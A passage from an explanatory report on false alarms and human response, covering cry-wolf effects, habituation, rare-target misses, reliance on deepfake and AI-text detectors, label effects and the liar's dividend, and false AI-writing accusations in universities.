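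The false alarms weakened compliance. Students whose alert was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect alert and 0.91 seconds for those with no alert. They agreed with 93% of the true alerts but only 35% of the false ones, so they weren't just matching their response rate to the alert's reliability. Dixon and colleagues think these students were checking the gauge each time. Misses had no such effect, and students with the miss-prone alert responded to a true alert in 0.37 seconds.

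The surprise was that false alarms seemed to weaken reliance too. Silence from this alert always meant that the gauge was fine, so the students could have concentrated on steering until it spoke. Their average steering error before any alert was 243, compared with 182 in the miss-prone group and 131 or less in the groups with a perfect alert or none. (The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance.)

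But the false-alarm group heard an alert on 72 of the 80 trials. A student who glanced at the gauge early may have been preparing for the next alert rather than doubting that silence meant nothing was wrong. Dixon and colleagues mention this possibility and two others. The frequent interruptions may have disrupted the steering, or the obvious false alarms may have damaged trust in the whole system.

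Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, ran a better-balanced test with a cue on every trial. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red "threat" or green "no threat" light, and learned after each trial whether they were right. The researchers measured how far each light shifted a student's willingness to report a threat, compared with blocks without lights.

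Students complied with the red light about equally whether the green light was right 75% or 95% of the time. But their reliance on the green light depended on how accurate the red light was. When the red light was right only 75% of the time, students showed no reliance on the green light, although it was right 90% of the time. Both kinds of error were equally visible in this experiment, so the result is hard to explain by false alarms being more obvious. This suggests that false alarms from consumer tools could also lead people to disregard accurate clean results.

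The students would also have done better by simply following the lights, because they gave the lights too little weight. In the two groups where one of the lights was only 75% accurate, the students performed about as well with the lights as without them.

A later experiment found a different pattern. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) had people in the UK decide over ten rounds how much to pay for protection against extreme weather. They randomly assigned each person an accurate forecast or one prone to false alarms or misses. In the first nine rounds, about 72% of the accurate forecast's warnings were correct, compared with 43% for the one prone to false alarms.

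False alarms reduced spending after a warning but had no effect without one, as Meyer's distinction predicts. Misses increased spending in both cases, which the distinction doesn't predict. All these effects were small compared with that of the probability shown in each forecast, such as a 60% or 85% chance of an extreme season.

#### Air traffic controllers

The cry-wolf effect is harder to find among professionals at work. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied radar data from around 495 alerts warning that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these controllers ignored true alerts or took longer to respond.

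One reason may be that controllers don't depend on the alarm. They could see the aircraft on radar, and often changed a plane's course before the alert sounded. Someone who gets a "fake" flag on a voice message usually has no other evidence to check it against. The comparison also covered only five centres, according to *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on nearly the same data, so it could have missed a modest effect.

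The estimated share of unhelpful alerts also depends on the definition. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) classed 62% of the same kind of warning as nuisance alerts, along with 91% of warnings that a plane was flying too low.

#### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Meteorologists call this share the false alarm ratio, which equals one minus the PPV and is different from the false positive rate.

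Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios between 1986 and 2004. After adjusting for other factors, they found that a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They didn't observe whether people took shelter, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

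Surveys that ask people what they did have given mixed results. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of severe weather. A county's actual false alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This is odd if distrust explains the behaviour, because people's impressions should then follow the actual ratio.

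In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual false alarm ratio didn't predict protective action either. But their data weren't well suited to finding an effect, because few participants had experienced reliable warnings. The average ratio was about 87%, and around 30% of participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false.

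People in that survey who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, as were people who thought alerts were accurate. Perhaps people who follow warnings closely notice both the false and the accurate ones, and also act on them. In NPR Illinois' *Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?* (2026), the researcher Trujillo-Falcón says the same of people who perceive more false alarms, and adds that the cry-wolf effect is weaker than one would expect. His team links warning fatigue to repetitive or ineffective warnings, not necessarily to the number of warnings.

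PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington study as the first evidence that false alarms make people less likely to follow weather warnings. But Lim and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study as evidence against the effect, because reducing false alarms didn't significantly change how many people complied.

The cry-wolf effect therefore seems real but not universal. It appears reliably in experiments where people learn an alarm's error rate over many trials and have other work to do. By contrast, most households get few tornado warnings and may never find out which were false. An always-on phishing filter is probably more like the experiments than a tornado siren is, because it can raise a false alarm every few weeks and users can often tell when it was wrong.

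### Habituation

People can become less responsive to alarms as they see more of them, even when the alarms are correct. This is hard to separate from the cry-wolf effect, because people who have seen many alarms have usually seen many false ones too.

People may stop heeding alarms because many were false or because they have spent too long under alert. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak partly separated these explanations in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*. They used location data from 17 million mobile devices to measure how much people moved after more than 3,000 air raid alerts between March and September 2022. At first people moved quickly after an alert, but the response shrank a lot over the months. It shrank about as much in places with few recent false alarms as in places with many, which counts against the explanation that false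 alarms led people to ignore alerts. It shrank more where people had recently spent longer under alert.

The researchers also checked whether people had found closer shelter. Movement to lower altitudes faded too, and so did the response of people who were away from home and couldn't easily hide in an inner room. The researchers estimate that 8% to 15% of civilian casualties in the later months would have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at the start.

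These data can't show whether residents stopped noticing the alerts or noticed them and decided to live with the danger. The response was about 50% stronger on days when the government also issued a special nationwide warning, which suggests many people could still react when they thought the risk was unusually high.

#### Brain scans and eye movements

Laboratory studies measure attention more directly. The brain usually responds less strongly to an image it has seen before, and the eyes stop at fewer points. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a computer security warning and fell further after that.

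Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 15 people for a working week. Each day the participants lay in a brain scanner and rated the severity of 40 security warnings, each shown four times among pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half were "polymorphic", changing their appearance by gaining a symbol or a red background, jiggling, or zooming into view.

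People's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition cut the number by about 0.25, or 0.76 over the four showings. The number rose by about 0.37 overnight, recovering roughly half of that loss. Vance and colleagues also report that this recovery shrank during the week, but the evidence is weak. The brain scans didn't show it, and the test statistic they give for the eye data corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, although they state that it is below 0.05.

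Changing the warnings slowed the loss of attention but didn't prevent it. Measured by eye tracking, attention to the changing warnings fell about a third more slowly within a day and about a fifth more slowly across days, but it didn't recover more overnight. The conference paper *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) also reports that changing warnings kept their advantage throughout a five-day experiment.

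#### Warnings on people's own phones

Seeing 160 warnings a day in a scanner is very different from ordinary computer use, and none of those warnings required a real decision. So Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which people installed apps on their own mobile devices for three weeks and saw an average of fewer than five permission warnings a day. By the end, people heeded the warnings much less. The decline was substantially slower among those whose warnings changed appearance, and their adherence was still high after three weeks.

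Some of the decline could be a cry-wolf effect, where people learn that nothing bad happens when they ignore a warning. But the changing design did better even though a new colour or animation doesn't make a warning more accurate, which is good evidence that habituation accounts for part of the decline.

Habituation can also stop people noticing that a familiar warning has changed. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its message then changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

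### The low-prevalence effect

People who search for something rare miss it more often when it does appear. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, with a task resembling airport baggage screening. Participants looked for a tool among other overlapping objects:

| Share of images with a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
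| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The low-prevalence effect also occurs among experts. In 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

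In *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants did simulated office work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1% than at the higher rates. Each participant in the 1% group received only about three attacks, so the result depends on a few responses from each of many people.

#### Why rare targets are easy to miss

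Part of the explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. They also want more evidence before they report a target, which is sensible if their only goal is to make as few mistakes as possible. If only 1% of bags contain a weapon, an ambiguous shape is probably harmless.

Signal detection theory shows how large the change should be. Suppose each image gives the searcher some amount of evidence, which follows a normal distribution with the same spread whether or not a target is present. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. A searcher who wants the fewest total errors should miss this share of targets at base rate π:

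miss rate = Φ( ln((1 − π)/π) / d′ − d′/2 )

where Φ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. A miss rate of 7% at a base rate of 50% corresponds to a d′ of about 2.95. The formula then gives miss rates of 23% at a base rate of 10% and 53% at 1%. The real participants missed 16% and 30%, so they shifted less than this ideal searcher would.

When targets are rare, people try to minimise the number of errors they make, which is neither irrational nor lazy. But that is the wrong goal when a missed weapon or a stolen password does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

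A better phishing filter is still worth having, but it helps less than would be expected from its error rates alone. Users who see less phishing get less practice at spotting it, so they are more likely to miss what remains. Suppose a better filter lets through 200 phishing emails instead of 500, but the share that users fail to recognise rises from 40% to 50%. The number of unrecognised emails falls from 200 to 100, but it would have fallen to 80 if users had stayed as alert.

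### Matching the remedy to the cause

The three effects leave different signs, which can help an organisation choose a remedy:

| Effect | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cry-wolf effect | People respond less to an alarm that is often wrong than to an accurate one they see equally often | Fewer false alarms |
| Habituation | The response fades even when alarms are right, and partly recovers after a break | Fewer alarms, or alarms that vary in appearance |
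| Low-prevalence effect | People miss more targets as targets become rarer, even without any alarms | Inserted test items, or a lower bar for reporting |

Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms can go too far. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter warning times had about equal effects on tornado casualties. They concluded that the weather service couldn't save lives by trading one for the other, which leaves better forecasting as the way to both reduce false alarms and lengthen warning times.

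Another option is to show people how likely each alarm is to be right. Participants in the experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues still responded to the forecast probabilities after many false alarms. If a filter shows whether a message carries a 20% or a 90% risk, users can save their effort for the riskier ones, whereas with identical banners they may treat every warning like the average one. Showing percentages works only if they are calibrated for the mail those users receive.

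Changing how a warning looks does not make it more accurate. If most of the warnings are false, a more noticeable design makes people spend more time on false alarms, and they may learn to distrust the new version as well. A new design could also make fake warnings harder to recognise, because users would no longer know what a real one looks like. Removing unnecessary warnings avoids both problems and makes the remaining ones less familiar.

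For rare targets, neither change is enough. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to get people to report more of them, and most failed. They succeeded with a series of short practice periods in which targets were common and people learned immediately whether they had been right. Afterwards, people stayed more willing to report a target for a while, even though targets were rare again and they got no feedback. People also miss some targets because they answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff found in the same year that rarity no longer increased misses in their task when people could correct their last answer, but in later studies with more realistic baggage images, people still missed many rare targets.

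Airports project fake weapons into X-ray images so that screeners see threats more often, and simulated phishing emails could do the same for people checking their inboxes. But the company that Lain and colleagues studied sent each participant only eight in 15 months, or about one in 2,000 emails for someone who gets 50 every working day. Raising the share of phishing to 1% would require a simulated attack every two working days, which takes time and might annoy people enough to make them ignore the exercise.

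Where people review flagged items, fewer false alarms can help with all three effects. Flags become less frequent and more trustworthy, and real targets become more common in the reviewer's queue, because the base rate there is the detector's PPV. Fewer false alarms don't help people find the targets that the detector never flagged. Someone has to look for those among a very large number of harmless items, where people are most likely to miss them.

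## How a detector's verdict changes what people believe

People who consult a detector usually already have an opinion about the item. The detector helps them if they change their minds when it is right and keep their opinion when it is wrong. Groh, Epstein and colleagues tested how well people do this, using the model that won a large public contest for deepfake detectors, in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (2021).

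Participants watched short videos, half of them deepfakes, and rated how confident they were that each one was fake or real. They then saw the model's estimate of the probability that the video was a deepfake, and could revise their answer. The 304 people recruited for the study classified 66% of the videos correctly at first and 73% after seeing the estimates. The effect depended on the quality of the estimate:

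| Videos | Model's estimate | Effect on people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of the 50 contest videos | Correct | 10.4% more accurate |
| The other 10 | Wrong or equivocal | 2.7% less accurate |
| One of those 10, a blurry deepfake | 28% likely to be fake | 18% less accurate |
| Deepfake of Kim Jong-un | 2% likely to be fake | Fell from 56% to 34% |
| Deepfake of Vladimir Putin | 8% likely to be fake | Fell from 70% to 55% |

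Most estimates changed nothing. People adjusted their confidence in 24% of trials and switched sides in 12%, typically after about three seconds of thought.

Participants who revised their answers after seeing the model's verdict were right on 73% of the contest videos, but they would have done better by copying the model, which got 80% right. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) gives the opposite impression by listing the 73% next to an accuracy of 65% for the model alone. That 65% comes from the contest's full set of 4,000 videos, of which the participants saw only 50. The average of many people's revised answers did beat the model, but a single user doesn't have that average.

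People who copied the model would have been wrong about the two political deepfakes. They could ask whether Putin would say such a thing in English, while the model had been trained on face swaps and these videos probably used a different technique. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, favours combining the model's judgment with one that people make without seeing it, so that a confident error by the model can't lead them to abandon a correct answer.

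People also underuse good advice in other tasks. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants used an AI lie detector to help them judge whether statements were lies. An accurate model had an AUROC of 0.90 on its own, but people using it reached only 0.76. With a poor model, which scored 0.54, people reached 0.57. Participants tended to reject the model's confident accusations, even correct ones.

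### Trust and dependence

Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure by asking people about it, while dependence is the behaviour of complying with a flag or relying on a clean result. In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both in 390 Americans who judged whether pictures of faces were real.

Each participant used two supposed AI systems, one with a stated false positive rate of 3% and one with a stated rate of 30%. Neither system used AI, and both gave correct verdicts exactly half the time. Participants reported nearly the same trust in each, at 3.75 on a seven-point scale for the 3% system and 3.62 for the 30% system. Their reported trust also didn't predict whether they followed the verdicts.

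The published rates can be rearranged to show how often people answered "real" after each verdict. Half of the participants had first read about harm done by deepfakes:

| Read about harm? | Stated FPR | After a "real" verdict | After a "synthetic" verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3% | 67% | 41% | 26 points |
| No | 30% | 74% | 47% | 27 points |
| Yes | 3% | 70% | 43% | 27 points |
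| Yes | 30% | 72% | 37% | 35 points |

The last column shows how much the verdict changed people's answers. People who said they distrusted both systems still changed their answers by 26 points or more in response to worthless verdicts. A tenfold difference in the stated false positive rate didn't reduce the verdicts' influence in either group.

The evidence is weak for Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that participants matched their reliance on the systems to how well the systems performed. People who hadn't read about harm followed fewer "synthetic" verdicts from the system with the higher false positive rate, but they followed more of its "real" verdicts. They may have assumed that a system with more false alarms misses fewer fakes, which is often true when two systems differ only in their threshold. People who had read about harm followed more "synthetic" verdicts from the worse system.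 Fear of deepfakes is an unlikely explanation, because the reading didn't raise the level of risk they reported.

#### After a visible mistake

Zhou's participants never learned which verdicts were wrong, but users of real detectors sometimes do. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) argues that one visible failure can reduce trust far more than many correct results can restore it. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but some asymmetry would be reasonable.

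Suppose a user thinks a detector's false positive rate is either 1% or 10%. A false alarm is ten times as likely if the rate is 10%, so seeing one multiplies the odds of the 10% rate by ten. A correct result on a genuine item multiplies those odds by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so it takes about 24 correct results to cancel one false alarm.

That reasoning holds only if the mistake is typical. A flag on a famous document such as the US Constitution is weak evidence of how the detector treats a student's new essay. *Show, Don't TELL* suggests that users might have forgiven the mistake if the result had included an explanation that the detector recognised the text.

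### Items without a label

A label on one item can also change what people think of the items around it. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied this with fact-checkers' warnings on false news headlines. If some headlines carry a warning, readers may assume somebody has checked the others and found them true.

In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried a "disputed" tag. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These effects are small. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that someone had checked and verified the headline.

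In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines, and a third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on 12 of the 16 true headlines.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | Both stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | Slightly less than with no stamps |
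| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | Slightly less than with no stamps |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

The second group had good reason to think better of unstamped headlines, because 16 of the 20 they saw were true, compared with half of all headlines. When both stamps were used, only half of the unstamped headlines were true, and the implied truth effect disappeared.

The "FALSE" stamps still did more good than harm, reducing the average willingness to share a false headline from 29.8% to about 21%. If both effects stayed the same size, stamping less than about a third of false headlines would do net harm. In practice, the implied truth effect should shrink as coverage falls, if people know how low the coverage is.

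#### The size of the mistake

The same reasoning applies to AI labels. If a platform checks a share c of its images, a missing label multiplies the odds that an image is AI-generated by

(1 − c × TPR) / (1 − c × FPR)

Suppose a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and 20% of images are AI-generated. If the platform checks only 30% of images, an unlabelled image has a 15% chance of being AI-generated. A user who believes the platform checks everything would put the chance at 2.5%. Most of this misplaced confidence comes from not knowing how few images the platform checks, rather than from the detector's errors.

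*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested AI labels and found that people fell more often for AI images that lacked one. They also fell more often for misleading posts with human-made images. Those images were correctly unlabelled, but a real photograph can still have a false caption. People seem to have taken the missing label as evidence about the whole post.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that British adults considered a text less accurate when it had an AI label, though the label had few wider effects. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with human-written Airbnb profiles, in which telling people that AI had written a profile reduced trust only when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

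### Doubt about real videos

People may apply a general warning about deepfakes to whatever they watch next, even though it gives no information about any particular video. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) put such a warning above some videos, telling viewers that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes and that computers could now make people appear to say things they never said.

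In the first experiment, an actor playing a politician promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. About 1,400 people saw either the real recording or a deepfake version. On a seven-point scale, the warning increased people's belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points when they saw the deepfake and 0.73 points when they saw the real recording. It therefore made people more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

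The second experiment used a real video from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the share of people who thought the video was fake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also left some people with a false belief about his record, as the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion fell by 14.1 percentage points.

People may take a general warning directly above a video as a warning about that video. The experiments are therefore better evidence about vague banners than about news reports that people read days earlier. Ternovski and colleagues didn't test how long the effect lasts.

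Suspicion of real recordings may also be growing without such banners. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) used an online game in which people judged whether voice clips were real, and compared the results with those of an earlier study. Accuracy on fake clips barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. As a result, a person's judgment that a clip is fake now multiplies the odds that it is fake by 2.0, down from about 2.7.

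The players were volunteers, and the game showed them convincing fakes more often than obvious ones, so these rates don't apply to ordinary phone calls. Taking part in a detection exercise can also make people suspicious. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, recruited participants became 0.9% more likely to report a deepfake with each video they saw. By the last of the 20 videos, they were about 18% better at identifying deepfakes and 18% worse at identifying real videos.

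### The liar's dividend

When people know that videos can be faked, someone caught in a real one can claim that it is fake. The law professors Chesney and Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults.

Participants learned about a real scandal in which a politician said something insensitive or embarrassing, and most then read an invented response. One kind of response suggested that nobody can know what is true any more. Another blamed the politician's opponents and called on followers to support the politician.

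Two of the experiments compared written reports with videos of the same remarks. For the written reports, both kinds of false denial, appealing to uncertainty and blaming opponents, raised support for the politician by about 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations compared with no response. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. For the videos, appealing to uncertainty didn't raise support in either experiment, and blaming opponents raised it only in the second, by 0.14 standard deviations.

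These gains may not depend much on the idea of fake news. Claims of misinformation worked better than an apology and at least as well as a simple denial, so part of the gain may come from denying the story at all. The claims also didn't consistently reduce belief in the scandal, so some people may support a politician who fights back even if they think the story is true.

The result for video may also be out of date. Schiff and colleagues ran the two experiments in February 2021 and November 2022, and the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) tested video again in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, and published the results in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. They showed participants real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with a claim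 that the politician was drunk.

Participants who read a false claim that the video was a deepfake rated one politician's leadership ability at 4.39 out of 7 and the other's at 4.07. Those who read an apology gave ratings of 2.97 and 3.01. The deepfake claim also made people more likely to think the video was manipulated.

This is a large difference, but every group read a response, so the experiment shows only that lying worked better than apologising, not that it worked better than silence. An apology confirms the accusation, so it may itself have lowered the ratings. In the researchers' analysis, people thinking the video was fake accounts for only 0.20 points of the average 1.22-point gap.

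In court, falsely claiming that a video is fake may help a defendant even if no one believes the claim. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that a defendant at the International Criminal Court can gain a procedural advantage just by raising the possibility.

#### When a detector supports the lie

A false positive would give such a claim apparently independent support. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the liar's dividend as the remaining probability that a genuine recording is fake after it has passed a detector. The same reasoning gives the probability after a false flag. For a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a well-informed viewer should believe:

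| Share of such recordings that are fake | Chance it is fake if it passed | Chance it is fake if flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 95% |

At a base rate of 10%, a false flag would give a careful viewer good reason to think that a previously implausible denial is probably true. The politician can also choose which results to publish. If ten detectors each have an FPR of 5% and make independent errors, the chance that at least one flags a genuine video is 40%. Viewers who see only that one flag would greatly overestimate its strength as evidence, which they can correct by asking for the other results.

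Nobody seems to have measured how much a detector's false flag adds to the credibility of a false denial. Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues showed participants a detector's verdict. Someone could already use a false flag to support a false denial, since Google's SynthID detector flagged apparently real photographs shared by politicians in October 2026. An experiment could show all participants the same genuine video and the same denial, and also show half of them a false flag.

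Signing authentic recordings when they are made could protect them, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that once most genuine recordings carry a signature, a missing one becomes a reason for doubt. A witness whose old phone can't sign recordings might then find it harder to prove that a recording is real.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when people's confidence in a verdict matches how often such verdicts are right. If 70% of a tool's flags are correct on the items someone checks, they should be about 70% confident in a flag. Clean results may be right much more or less often than flags, so a single level of trust in the detector rarely suits both.

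Average trust can also look reasonable while people follow the wrong verdicts. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measured under-reliance, where people reject correct advice, and over-reliance, where they accept wrong advice. On one question-answering task, the rates were about 41% and 35%. Making everyone more trusting would reduce the first error but increase the second. (Asking people how much they trusted the assistant hardly changed either rate.)

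Users also need to know how good their own judgment is. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged deepfake videos, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Someone that overconfident will overrule a good detector too often. Feedback can help. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers tried to pick the human-written text from each pair, and those who learned the answer after each pair became more accurate and judged their own ability better.

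#### Percentages, counts and "inconclusive"

People can read "98% AI-generated" as a probability or as a share of the text. Schnell points out that it could also mean the probability that the student used AI at some point. Even a clear percentage can mislead people, as the 2% estimate for the Kim deepfake did.

Natural frequencies, such as "of 100 flagged essays like this one, 30 were written by students", avoid that ambiguity. They have helped people interpret medical test results, but this doesn't prove that they would improve decisions about AI detectors. They also require a base rate, which someone checking a suspicious voicemail usually doesn't know.

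An "inconclusive" result is useful when a file is too short or blurry to judge. But a tool that based this result only on the score wouldn't have prevented the worst errors in Groh's experiment, because scores of 2% and 8% look conclusive. The tool would also have to detect when a video is unlike those it was trained on. Some users may also take "inconclusive" as a hint that the file is fake, much as Ternovski's participants reacted to a vague warning.

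The best direct evidence favours showing people the reasons for a verdict but not the verdict itself. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested displays for an AI fact-checking assistant on cases where the AI was unsure. Displays that caused over-reliance helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. Showing only the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and didn't significantly change it when the AI was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

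Showing users the evidence behind a verdict may help less with deepfakes than with fact-checks, because a faint pattern in an image's pixels is harder to assess than fact-checking evidence. A detector could still show the suspicious part of a video, or the earlier publication of a photograph, and let the user judge it.

For clean results, the headline experiments suggest a simpler improvement: distinguishing "checked, nothing found" from "not checked". This would remove the ambiguity behind the implied truth effect. But tools shouldn't label clean results "real". People in Zhou's experiment followed "real" verdicts more readily than "synthetic" ones, so a missed fake with that label would be especially convincing.

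## What false accusations do to people and institutions

People get better at spotting AI text when they learn the right answer after each guess, but teachers and editors who act on a flag seldom find out whether it was right. A plagiarism checker points to the text a student copied, so anyone can compare it with the student's work. The University of Oxford's *The question of AI detection* explains that an AI detector provides no such source, so a teacher can't verify its result on real student work.

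### Why neither side learns the error rate

An honest student knows that a flag is false but usually can't prove it. The teacher can ask flagged students whether they used AI, but their answers may not tell her much about how often the detector is right. Suppose it flags 20 essays in a year, and 15 of the students used AI. Six of them admit it, while the other nine deny it, as do the five honest students. The teacher hears 6 admissions and 14 denials, which is also what she would hear if all 20 had used AI, or if only those six had. Anywhere from 30% to 100% of the flags could be correct. If an honest student confesses in the hope of a lighter penalty, the true share could be below 30%. She also learns nothing about the AI essays that the detector missed.

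In *A brief update*, Mills, a writing teacher, reports that Turnitin flagged many more of her students' essays in autumn 2025 than before. She met the students, and often apologised and agreed that the flag was wrong. She suspects that a change in Turnitin's software caused more false positives. But she gives students the benefit of the doubt if they deny using AI, can discuss the essay and can show how they wrote it. Some students who meet those conditions may still have used AI, so we can't tell from her meetings how much of the rise came from false alarms.

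Accused writers can sometimes discredit a flag without proving their innocence. Pangram labelled deBoer's whole essay human but flagged a section of it as AI. When he split that section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled those human. This inconsistency is a good reason to distrust the flag, but it can't establish who wrote the section. DeBoer acknowledged that his own certainty wouldn't convince anyone else.

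### The argument for banning detectors

*Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) argues that schools and universities shouldn't use AI detectors at all. Many universities can find a student guilty only if misconduct is more likely than not. That probability depends on the base rate, which the university doesn't know, so the paper concludes that a detector's flag can't meet the standard.

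The paper also rejects the usual ways of confirming a flag. A teacher who already suspects a student will notice the word "delve" and overlook the personal details. A second detector may share the first one's flaws. A chatbot's answer to the same assignment will resemble many honest answers because both follow the same instructions. A change from earlier work may mean that the student has improved. Although the burden of proof is formally on the university, in practice the student often has to prove that they didn't use AI.

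The claim about base rates goes too far. A university doesn't need the exact base rate to know that a flag is more likely right than wrong. With the error rates in the paper's example, which match those of the invented class, it only needs to know that AI wrote more than 1.1% of the student papers.

There is some evidence that it often does. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a survey in which 12% of British undergraduates put AI-generated text directly into their submissions, up from 3% in 2024. But this is a share of students, not of papers. If each of them did it in one paper out of ten, only 1.2% of papers would contain such text, which is barely enough.

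Bassett and colleagues also say that no combination of flags, style changes, missing drafts and confessions made under pressure can ever make misconduct more likely than not. That can't be true in general, because several weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case as long as they don't all come from the same cause. The paper points out that a human could have written any text a detector flags. This rules out certainty, but the standard only requires that misconduct be more likely than not.

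Their case is stronger for individual students. An FPR of 1% is an average over many writers. If a detector wrongly flags 30% of essays written in one student's style, a flag on her essay has only a 25% chance of being right at a base rate of 10%. A lower average FPR makes such students rarer, but the university still can't tell who they are unless it has other essays they wrote under supervision. "More likely than not" is also a low bar for punishment. If 91% of flags are correct and the university punishes every flagged student, it punishes one honest student for every ten who used AI.

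Defenders of detectors mostly don't propose deciding a case on a score alone. Do, who founded an education technology company, argues that a score can justify a closer look but never a verdict. This works best with a very low false positive rate. At 0.01%, checking 10,000 honest essays would lead to about one needless inquiry, compared with 100 at 1%. Bassett and colleagues come close to agreeing. They accept that a flag may warrant further investigation, and they call a student's inability to discuss their own work strong evidence. The remaining dispute is over whether staff can investigate fairly once they have seen a flag, and how much harm the investigation itself does.

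### Vanderbilt and Australian Catholic University

Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We’re Disabling Turnitin’s AI Detector* (2023) estimates how many papers the detector could have wrongly flagged. Vanderbilt submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so the 1% false positive rate Turnitin claimed would mean about 750 false flags.

The figure of 750 papers is a projection, since the detector didn't exist in 2022, and Vanderbilt did not report a count of wrongly accused students. Its arithmetic is reasonable for that year, when students wrote nearly all of their papers without ChatGPT, but the result depends heavily on the detector. At the 0.01% false positive rate that Pangram 4 achieved on old web pages, the figure would be seven or eight papers. Vanderbilt also complained that Turnitin had added the feature with less than a day's notice, had at first given universities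 no way to turn it off, and hadn't explained how the detector worked.

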